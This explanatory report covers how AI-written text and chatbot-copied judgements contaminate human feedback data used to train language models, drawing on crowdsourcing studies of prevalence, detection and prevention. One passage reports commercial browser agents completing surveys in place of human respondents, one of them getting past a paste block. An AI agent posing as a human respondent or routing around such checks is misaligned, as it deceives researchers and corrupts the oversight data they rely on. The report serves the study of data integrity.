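# AI-written material in human feedback data, and the feedback loops it can start

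## How human feedback trains a model, and where AI-written material gets in

Human feedback data are the example answers, comparisons, ratings and critiques that AI developers collect from people to train or test a model. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of writing. After that stage, a model is fluent but not very useful as an assistant. If asked who was president in 2006, it may give the name and then continue with text that reads like an almanac. Further training on human feedback teaches it to answer the question and stop. People paid to give this feedback are called annotators, and they work either on crowdsourcing platforms or as contractors for data companies.

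Annotators have had access to capable chatbots since the end of 2022. Some use them to do the work, and model outputs may influence others who intend to do it themselves. As a result, developers record as human some text and judgements that a model supplied or shaped, which this report calls contamination. Training the next model on contaminated data can start a feedback loop in which model outputs influence later models.

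### What annotators produce

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner to ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. A model trained on example answers learns to reproduce whatever the annotators typed, piece by piece.

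The contractors also ranked model-written answers to about 33,000 prompts. They put between four and nine answers to each prompt in order, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. A preference label records which answer in a pair an annotator judged better. Contractors also rated answers from 1 to 7, and much of the evidence that InstructGPT worked came from their judgements. Contamination can therefore distort a model's evaluation as well as its training.

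According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ratings usually play a smaller part in training than rankings do. Written critiques of an answer carry more information than a simple choice between answers, but they are harder to collect, and fewer projects have pursued them. Rubrics have become important since late 2024. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, with items such as "includes exactly five artifacts". During training, a grading model uses it to score every answer that the model being trained tries on that prompt. Developers intentionally have models write many rubrics, but people still write some. In an account published in Longreads (2026), a contractor described typing rubrics into a shared database.

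Much of this is skilled work. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likened it to editing. Nieman Lab found reporters with over a decade of experience among the workers on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Workers there draft test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar.

### From one comparison to a trained model

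Take a prompt of the kind that InstructGPT's users sent in, a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. An annotator reads two answers, A and B, and picks A. Developers rarely have enough labels to steer a model with them directly, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the reward r. The usual formula turns two rewards into a probability:

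P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 for A gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. They compared it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

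Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. It therefore gives A a 27 percent chance of being chosen, but the annotator chose A. Training minimises a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which here is 1.31, by adjusting the reward model's weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. If A's score eventually exceeds B's by 1, the penalty falls to 0.31. The same weights score every other answer, so the adjustment also raises the scores of answers that resemble A in whatever respects the reward model has picked up, perhaps a warmer tone or greater length.

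In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the same preference labels.

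This calculation does not include the annotator's reasons, so a choice made after ten minutes of thought counts the same as one pasted from a chatbot. An odd label does not reveal chatbot use either, since honest annotators often differ. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

### The ways in

Annotators asked to write example answers, critiques, rubrics or prompts can have a chatbot write them. Those paid by the piece have a clear motive, because they earn more by working faster. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that a third or more of the summaries in one small crowdsourced writing task came from a model. Detectors can sometimes recognize model-written text by its style.

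A copied label is a judgement that the annotator took from a model instead of forming it. It leaves much less evidence than copied text does. Preference labels and ratings are bounded responses, meaning that the annotator chooses from fixed options, and a choice such as "A" has no writing style to identify. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe annotators as choosing between their own judgement, which takes effort, and a "cheap signal", such as a chatbot's verdict, which takes almost none. Some people copy on every item, and others think about some items and copy the rest.

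To save time, some annotation software shows annotators a label suggested by a model, which they can accept or change. Using these suggestions isn't cheating, but they can sway an annotator who is honestly trying to decide. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too heavily on AI suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong.

Preference drift is a lasting change in what a person prefers, caused by exposure to model outputs. It can affect annotators even if they don't use a model while labelling. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day might come to think that good answers look like that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, among the common sources of error, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. However, fatigue or practice could also change labels over time, and an audit that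 compares annotators only with one another would miss a change they all shared. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on preferences among the field's open questions.

An AI agent can also replace the worker entirely. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by operating a web browser. With access to a worker's account, it could read the instructions, fill in the form and go on to the next item. It could supply both text and labels, and a person might never look at the answers being compared.

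The ways in differ a good deal in who is aware of what.

| Way in | Does the annotator know? | Does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a model | Yes | No, unless the annotator says so or a detector catches it |
| Copied label | Yes | No, and a single label offers nothing to detect |
| Suggested label | Knows that a suggestion appeared, but may not know whether it changed the answer | Yes, if it designed the interface; perhaps not, if a data company did |
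| Preference drift | Probably not | No |
| AI agent in the worker's place | The account holder knows, but has judged nothing | No |

A ban on chatbots, even a perfectly enforced one, would leave suggested labels and preference drift untouched.

### Contamination, declared AI feedback and text from the web

Developers also deliberately use models as labellers on a large scale. In this declared AI feedback, the developer picks the model, writes its instructions and records that the labels came from a model. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model revises answers to follow written principles and then judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a model's label at less than a cent. This price gap also gives annotators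 a reason to copy labels from a model, and a developer who buys copied labels pays a hundred times what they would cost directly from a model.

Overpaying for AI labels presented as human is a smaller problem than the bias they can hide. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. A developer who knows which labels came from a model can allow for that bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) keeps human and AI labels in separate sets and defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and the human ones. This comparison requires a set containing only human labels. If labels copied from a model enter the human set, the two sets become more alike, and the bias looks smaller than it is.

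Developers have long allowed for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, and such errors pull every preference toward fifty-fifty without reversing it. Labels copied from a chatbot pull preferences toward whichever answer the chatbot picks more often, which can reverse them. In a hypothetical case, 60 percent of people prefer B to A, and a popular chatbot picks A 95 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the labels are coin flips, B still wins with 57 percent. If that 30 percent comes from the chatbot instead, A wins with about 56 percent, and the reward model learns to prefer A even though most people prefer B. With these numbers, A wins once copied labels exceed roughly 18 percent of the total.

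How much this matters depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may give evidence of something the designers do not know, such as a fact or a community's views. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI's researchers selected contractors partly for agreement with them and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An early Anthropic project, which let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, falls under evidence.

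If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a label copied from a chatbot does little harm as long as the chatbot judges as the designers would. If they give evidence, the developer is paying for independent judgements. Ten people who consulted the same chatbot provide little more evidence than one, even when the chatbot is right, but their agreement will look like confirmation. On the authority view, which treats annotators as representatives, a copied label arguably has no force even where it matches what the annotator would have chosen, because a chatbot represents nobody. Most of these objections don't apply to declared AI feedback, since nobody mistakes it for a person's testimony or vote.

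Even an uncontaminated label is not a pure reading of human values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats annotators' working conditions as another possible source of distortion. Contamination should therefore be judged against the label the same person would have given unaided, flaws included.

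AI-written text from the web is a separate problem. Developers collect web pages as samples of writing for the first stage of training, and few of those pages come with any assurance that they record a particular person's judgment. The best-known worry about AI-written web text is model collapse, in which models' output can become progressively narrower as they train repeatedly on model-written text. Contaminated feedback involves far fewer words, but developers use feedback to learn what people want.

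### The loop and its links

The worry appeared in print in mid-2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues warned that crowdsourced data might no longer be the "human gold standard" against which researchers check models, and connected this with the prospect of models trained on model-written text. A report by MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*, linked workers' use of AI to poor pay and pressure to finish many tasks quickly. Soon afterwards, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsourcing to chatbots was "defeating the purpose of human oversight". They gave it one sentence, under mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care, and classed such mistakes as tractable. That seems right for an annotator who cuts corners,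 but it fits preference drift less well. Their notation treats a label as a function of the person, the example and random noise, with no term for a second model that many annotators consult.

Training on human feedback is designed as a cycle in which a model writes answers, annotators judge them, and the labels train the next model, whose answers go back to annotators. As long as the judgements are the annotators' own, the cycle corrects the model. The feedback loop discussed here starts when a model's output also shapes the judgements. The labels then pass some of that model's preferences to the next model, which in turn shapes the next round of labels.

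For AI-written material to affect the trained model, an AI model's text or verdict has to reach the annotator and change the label. If the annotator would have chosen the same answer as the chatbot, copying doesn't change that record, though it may still make the labels less independent. Enough of the changed labels then have to pass quality control. Checks that reward agreement between annotators may help them pass, since people who copy from the same source agree with one another. Training then has to pick up the shift. Scattered errors would largely cancel out, but a consistent tilt toward one style or opinion is the sort of pattern that a reward model learns.

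Finally, a loop requires annotators to later use or judge the model they helped to train, or one that has learned from it. Annotators who consult one company's chatbot while labelling for another pass influence from the first company's model to the second's, but that alone does not create a loop. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", although most of their own comparisons came from models trained only on example answers. Repeated rounds have since become common. Lambert reports that developers want labels on the outputs of the model family in training, because labels on other models' answers work less well. Annotators therefore keep judging successors of the models they have already judged.

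## Measuring AI use in one writing task: summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

In June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research, and estimated how many of them had used a model to do it. The prevalence of AI use can mean the share of workers who use AI or the share of submissions that involve it. These shares can differ widely when a few people do hundreds of tasks each. Here 44 workers wrote 46 summaries, so the two shares were nearly the same.

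The task came from a 2019 experiment on what gets lost when people summarise one another's summaries. Each worker read an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and wrote a summary of at least 100 words, for one dollar. The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. It also suited them because the 2019 experiment had produced summaries that predated ChatGPT.

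### A detector built for the task

General-purpose detectors did poorly on these texts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier to distinguish human from AI text. They used the 16 original abstracts and 128 of the 2019 summaries as human examples, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the workers' instructions as AI examples. The classifier correctly labelled 99 percent of the texts held back for testing, and 97 percent when those texts summarised abstracts missing from its training data. Each test covered fewer than a hundred texts.

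The classifier estimates the probability that ChatGPT wrote each summary, and the researchers have to pick a cutoff. At a cutoff of 50 percent, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46 percent (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 61). At 98 percent, it flagged 15, or 33 percent (interval 20 to 45). The paper's headline range of 33 to 46 percent therefore reflects only the six summaries that scored between the two cutoffs, and leaves out the larger uncertainty from the small sample. AI use is very unlikely to have been rare on this task, but the results are consistent with either a quarter or half of workers using it. The intervals also don't account for classifier errors.

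The researchers checked those verdicts against logged keystrokes. Workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. They typed the other five entirely in the text box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This supports the classifier's verdicts only weakly, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45 percent of human texts would still label all five correctly about one time in 20.

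Pasting doesn't prove AI use, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. The researchers measured the longest passage that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, that passage was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, and the classifier had flagged 10 of them. Most of the text in those 13 summaries came from somewhere other than the abstract. A chatbot is the most likely source, though a worker who wrote the summary in a word processor and pasted it in would produce the same result.

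### The repeat on Prolific

About a month later the team ran the task again on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Two Prolific employees joined as co-authors. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reported on 168 workers. The 2025 journal version, under the same title, gives 161 workers and the same estimates. The researchers trained a new classifier on 1,733 texts, and this time the AI examples included summaries from GPT-4.

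Counting the summaries that scored above the 50 percent cutoff gave an estimated share of AI use of 33.3 percent (interval 26 to 40). Averaging the classifier's probabilities gave 35.2 percent, and correcting the count for the classifier's known errors gave 35.4 percent. GPTZero's estimate was 28.5 percent. Because the sample was larger, the estimate of about a third is much firmer than it was on Mechanical Turk, at least for this task in the summer of 2023.

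Workers pasted text in 53 percent of summaries on Prolific and 89 percent on Mechanical Turk. The classifier flagged 55 percent of the summaries that involved copying and pasting, and 9 percent of those that did not. Since the classifier had no information about pasting, the gap suggests that it was detecting real AI use. Some of the workers who were flagged without pasting may have retyped a chatbot's answer, but others may have written their own summaries and been flagged by mistake.

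### Correcting a raw count

False alarms push a raw count up, and AI texts that slip past the classifier push it down. Suppose the classifier flags a share *d* of AI texts (its detection rate) and a share *f* of human texts (its false-positive rate). If the true share of AI texts is *t*, the flagged share will be *d* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

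This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers, using a false-positive rate measured on papers from before ChatGPT. For the summary task, the false-positive rate can be measured on the 2019 summaries.

Take invented error rates of 2 percent for false positives and 90 percent for detection. If the classifier flags 33.3 percent of texts, the formula gives 31.3 / 88, or 35.6 percent, so the correction barely matters. If it flags 3 percent, the formula gives 1 / 88, or 1.1 percent, and nearly two-thirds of the raw figure disappears. Small changes in the false-positive rate then decide the answer:

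| False-positive rate | True share if 33.3% flagged | True share if 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.3% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 35.6% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 34.8% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 submissions with a true AI share of 1.1 percent, about 11 involve AI, and the classifier flags 10 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 989 human submissions, or about 20. Two out of three flagged workers therefore did not use AI, and a researcher who refused to pay everyone flagged would mostly be punishing honest people.

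To measure low prevalence, researchers therefore need to know the classifier's false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. The test set for the Prolific classifier contained 71 human texts, so one false positive would have changed the measured rate by 1.4 points. Even with 1,000 human texts, a measured rate of 2 percent would be uncertain by nearly a point in either direction. If the classifier then flagged 3 percent of the summaries, the true share written with AI could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2 percent. If the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate, the correction formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different classification problem, sets such results to zero.

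The classifier's error rates on test texts may also differ from its error rates on the workers' summaries. Prolific workers in 2023 did not necessarily write like Mechanical Turk workers in 2019, and an edited chatbot draft is harder to detect than one pasted whole. If the 9 percent of flagged summaries without pasting were all false alarms, and the classifier caught 96.5 percent of AI texts as it did in testing, the Prolific estimate would drop from 33.3 to about 28 percent. The main finding would still hold, but the same false-positive rate would make a prevalence of 1 or 2 percent unmeasurable.

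Short answers make the estimate less reliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on surveys that an AI agent had filled in while imitating a particular respondent. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the best existing detectors caught 12 percent of the AI submissions on average. That leaves a denominator of 7 points in the formula, so each extra percentage point of flagged answers adds 14 points to the estimated prevalence. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided this weakness by using workers' own chat histories, and found AI help in 1 percent of Prolific submissions.

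### Requests and hurdles

Three weeks after the first Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues tried to prevent AI use. They divided 720 workers at random into nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The indirect request asked workers to summarise the abstract in their own words. The direct one told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. For hurdles, the researchers either showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text, or disabled copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates of AI use were as follows:

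| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request together with the image cut estimated AI use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Each group had about 80 workers, so most of the figures are uncertain by five to seven percentage points, and small differences within the table mean little. Across all groups, the direct request and both hurdles reduced AI use, while the indirect request had no clear effect.

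The measures may have reduced AI use by more than the table shows. False positives remain even when workers stop using AI, so they inflate every figure in the table. With the 9 percent false-positive rate considered above, real use would have fallen from about 21 to 8 percent, a drop of nearly two-thirds instead of two-fifths. This calculation is rough because the table averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting texts above a cutoff.

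Afterwards the researchers asked workers whether they had used AI, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. They compared the replies with two strict signs of AI use. One was finishing faster than a person could plausibly read the abstract and type the summary, assuming 400 words a minute for reading and 80 for typing. The other was a set of blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when a user copied an answer in a certain way. These signs miss most AI use but should produce few false positives. They flagged 31 workers, and only 11 of them admitted using AI. Another 31 workers admitted using AI although neither the signs nor the classifier had flagged them, so the classifier also missed real cases.

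Across the nine groups, about 8 percent of workers admitted using AI. If all AI users admitted it at the same rate as those 31, roughly one in three, the true share would be about 23 percent. That is close to the classifier's average of 22 percent, but because the admission rate is based on so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 40 percent.

Asking people not to use AI also made them less willing to admit using it. Among workers who faced no hurdle, the direct request lowered admissions from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. Relying on self-reports would have made the request look far more effective than it was. Disabling paste, one of the hurdles, also makes AI use harder to detect, because pasting is one of the best clues that a worker used a chatbot.

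The image hurdle had a short life. While the team was writing up its results, ChatGPT gained the ability to read images.

### Surveys on the same platforms

Summarising is only one kind of crowd work, and it is unusually tempting to do with AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a task closer to everyday research, a short survey about drones and privacy with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They ran it in July and August 2025 with 250 people, in five groups of about 50.

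The researchers logged what people copied and pasted rather than judging their style. They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted text from elsewhere, with a ten-word minimum, anyone who pasted at least once for every open question, and anyone who said they had used AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8 percent) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84 percent) on Mechanical Turk.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but both figures are uncertain. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that anyone they flagged had used AI. Their rules would miss a person who photographs a question and pastes a single answer, and would wrongly flag some people who write in a separate editor. On Mechanical Turk, 41 percent of participants had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 accounts may have belonged to fewer than 49 independent people. On Prolific, four people out of 50 is compatible with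 a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, though a larger sample supports the figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) used keystroke logs from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9 percent had submitted answers consistent with AI help or some other form of outsourcing, despite measures to deter them.

The tasks and detection methods differed, so these results don't show that AI use on Prolific fell from a third in 2023 to under a tenth in 2025.

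Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results here too. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four to zero, but a change that small could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants still used AI. In addition, 29 percent gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Some participants had apparently switched off the script that blocked pasting.

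In February 2026 they also ran three commercial browser agents through the survey, 30 times for each version. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey 17 times. Blocking paste didn't stop it, because it entered text without triggering a paste, and it completed that version 18 times. It never completed the version that asked people not to use AI, although a determined person could ignore that request. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the version with the request 7 times, but never the version that blocked pasting, because it relied on paste to fill in the form. Google's Gemini agent didn't complete any version.

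Speed is a poor guide to whether a worker used AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who had worked with crowdsourced text. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. Workers who admitted using AI on the summary task spent 22 percent less time on it. But in the drone survey, the people flagged for AI use took longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be chance.

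*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports another widely cited figure, that 34 percent of participants from Prolific said they had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. This doesn't confirm the result of the Prolific summary study, because that study estimated how many people used AI on one particular task, while Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about people's survey work in general. Someone who once had a chatbot polish a paragraph would count toward the 34 percent, even if they wrote every other answer themselves. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and under 10 percent used it very frequently.

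Many of those who used AI said they did so when instructions were unclear, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Developers have less reason to worry about a chatbot that helps people express their opinions than about one that supplies the opinions, but they may not be able to tell from the finished text which happened.

### More complete, and more alike

The 2019 researchers had marked the words in each abstract that identified who took part in the medical study, what treatment they received and what happened to them. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI kept 40 percent of these keywords, against 31 percent for those it labelled human. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI kept a share 5.8 percentage points lower. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that these workers became wary of reusing the abstract's wording. A data company that checks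 summaries for completeness would therefore tend to favour the AI-written ones, and a ban on AI could appear to lower quality.

The AI summaries were also more alike than the human ones. To measure homogeneity, or how similar different people's responses to the same task are, the researchers compared pairs of summaries of the same abstract and looked for the longest series of words that appeared in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. On their scale, AI summaries scored 45.6 percent and human ones 27.1 percent.

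This difference may come partly from the method, because the classifier selects texts that resemble ChatGPT's summaries, and texts that resemble one source tend to resemble one another. Xu and Malkin avoided that problem because they sorted people mainly by pasting, and they still found that suspected AI answers were closer to each other in meaning. However, 41 of the 46 people they suspected came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so it is hard to separate differences between AI users and others from differences between the two platforms.

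Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided both difficulties by comparing answers people gave before ChatGPT's release with answers the researchers generated using AI. The AI answers were again more homogeneous, and more positive, especially about social groups. Since the researchers wrote the prompts, the comparison doesn't show what workers submit. All three studies found a loss of variety despite having different flaws, so this is one of the better-supported findings here.

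For human feedback data, this matters most where developers want to see how many different people would answer a question. If one chatbot wrote a third of the example answers, the set would contain fewer independent ways of writing than you would expect from the number of contributors.

### From summaries to preference labels

Workers can easily give a summary task to a chatbot because everything it needs is already on their screen. They can paste in the instructions and the abstract, then copy the output into the answer box. Writing an example answer for a language model is much the same, since the annotator receives a prompt that a chatbot could answer directly. The summary studies therefore give reason to worry about AI use in example answers and, to a lesser degree, in critiques and rubrics. They don't show how often contractors use AI, because data companies may select, train and supervise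 contractors in ways that an open platform does not.

When labeling preferences, an annotator only has to choose an answer, so a chatbot saves no typing. It can save reading and thinking, which may take a lot of effort when the answers are long or technical. But the annotator has to copy the prompt and both answers into the chatbot, and someone who just wants to finish can click at random instead, which adds only noise to the data.

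The drone survey contains a hint of this behaviour. One multiple-choice question tested people's understanding of a paragraph. All the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, but only 67 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91 percent of the others. Some of the suspected users probably had a chatbot write their open answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. But most of them came from Mechanical Turk, where careless answers were common long before chatbots, so the evidence is only suggestive.

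The balance could also shift as copying gets easier. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that workers would soon use AI for multiple-choice questions, if they weren't already, and a browser agent can read both answers and click on one without the annotator copying any text. In the earlier hypothetical example, copied labels reversed the majority's preference once they made up about 18 percent of all labels. The share of summaries written with AI, a third, is well above that, but it can't be applied to labels.

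## How much data is affected: matched chat histories and the dispute over AI respondents

The summary studies measured AI use on a single task. Sehgal and colleagues looked at workers' activity across all their studies. They collected the ChatGPT conversation histories of 408 people who work on Prolific, along with the platform's list of the studies each person had taken part in. The records cover 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, from December 2022 to February 2026.

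### Matching chats to submissions

Prolific logs when a worker starts and finishes each study, and ChatGPT timestamps every message. The researchers looked for messages that workers sent between those two times and found them in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76 percent. Because some of these messages had nothing to do with the study, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of it. Supplying even a single rating counted, whether or not the study allowed AI, but explaining an instruction or tidying the grammar of a worker's own answer did not.

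By this definition, ChatGPT helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent of the total (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 1.32). The researchers could not check whether workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them. In 40 percent of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was a median of 29 percent of the time spent on the study. Because most of the help was brief, the share of individual answers that came from ChatGPT is probably below 1 percent.

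To test the classifier, the lead author read 100 of the submissions with overlapping messages and agreed with it on 88. Two raters who each label about half the submissions positive would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (88 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Nobody checked the lead author's judgements, but errors of this size can't change the estimate much. If all 12 disagreements were false alarms, the true figure would be about 0.8 percent, and if all were misses, about 1.2 percent. Even counting every submission with an overlapping message would give 1.76 percent.

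A far higher share of workers, 68.4 percent, had used ChatGPT this way at least once in three years, during which they averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Only 13.5 percent used it for 2 percent or more of their submissions. The researchers found no increase over time, although chatbots became much more capable in those years.

Workers report less AI use than these histories contain. In July 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11 percent of those asked directly said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person read a list of statements and reported only how many were true. Only some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference between the average counts gives the share of workers who had used it. This method gave 14 percent, and the difference from 11 percent was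 not statistically significant.

About 63 percent of Prolific workers use ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 percent of them had used it on a study, at least 43 percent of all workers would have done so, three or four times the share the survey found. The 408 workers were unusually experienced, which may explain part of the gap. Many others have probably forgotten, or don't think of a quick question to ChatGPT as help. Embarrassment seems a weaker explanation, since hiding the answers made little difference.

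The 1 percent estimate is biased upward because it covers only weekly ChatGPT users, who presumably use ChatGPT on studies more than other workers do. It is also biased downward because 76.5 percent of them used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no record of those chats. If those other services had helped with twice as many submissions as ChatGPT did, the total would still be only 3 percent.

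Selection bias is harder to account for. Only 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their chat histories, and those who relied on ChatGPT most may have been the least willing. The researchers found similar ChatGPT use among donors who later shared their Prolific records and donors who did not. However, everyone in that comparison had already agreed to share their chats. Prolific is also among the better platforms for data quality, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

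### Twenty-one workers

Assisted submissions came mostly from a few people. The 21 heaviest users, about 5 percent of the group, produced 64.1 percent of the 7,100 assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged about 7 each.

The 21 heavy users made more submissions than the others, but not nearly enough to explain this. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate from 1.00 to 0.40 percent, which implies that they made roughly 80,000 of the 712,930 submissions, or nearly 4,000 each, compared with about 1,600 each for the others. Each heavy user therefore did two to three times as many studies as the others, on average, but used ChatGPT on about 33 times as many. Even so, the heavy users used it on only 5 or 6 percent of their submissions on average.

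If a developer recruits ten workers from a similar pool to compare chatbot answers, and each supplies a tenth of the labels, the chance of recruiting at least one heavy user is about 40 percent. If that person uses ChatGPT at the average heavy-user rate, only about half a percent of the project's labels will involve it. But labelling projects give each worker the same kind of task repeatedly, so someone who finds that ChatGPT does it well could use it every time. Then 10 percent of the labels would be copied from ChatGPT. With two such workers the share would be 20 percent, enough to reverse the majority's preference in the earlier hypothetical.

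Sehgal and colleagues don't report whether heavy users spread their ChatGPT use evenly or relied on it for particular kinds of study. Either way, a platform-wide average is a poor guide to a small dataset. In a project with thousands of annotators, individual habits would tend to average out, unless the annotators who use AI also do most of the annotation.

Assistance was most common among people who used ChatGPT heavily in general, not among those who made the most submissions per day. An increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use roughly doubled the odds of assistance. The odds were also higher on longer and better-paid studies. This is a bad sign for human feedback data, because comparing long or technical answers takes time and usually pays more than a short survey.

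### Choices and opinions as well as text

Respondents used ChatGPT for bounded responses as well as free text, even though clicking at random is easier than consulting a chatbot. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6 percent involved bounded responses, which here include exact answers such as numbers, and 57.5 percent involved free text. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some submissions included both.

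Workers could still be far less likely to use ChatGPT for any given rating than for any given paragraph, because surveys usually contain many more fixed-choice questions than open ones. Assisted submissions with bounded responses made up only about half a percent of all submissions, but they show that some workers ask a chatbot which option to pick.

ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response in 55.1 percent of assisted submissions, and for a question of knowledge or reasoning in 52.2 percent. The subjective group includes autobiographical answers, attitudes and preferences, and evaluations such as annotation. Preference labels would fall into this group, but the published figures don't separate annotation from the rest.

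Detection tools have focused on text. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool, released in May 2025, that looks for AI-assisted answers but examines only open-ended questions. In February 2026 Prolific added a bot check that looks for non-human behaviour on every type of question. A person who gets an answer from ChatGPT in another window and then selects it in the survey would probably pass, since a person is still operating the page.

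### Payment for assisted work

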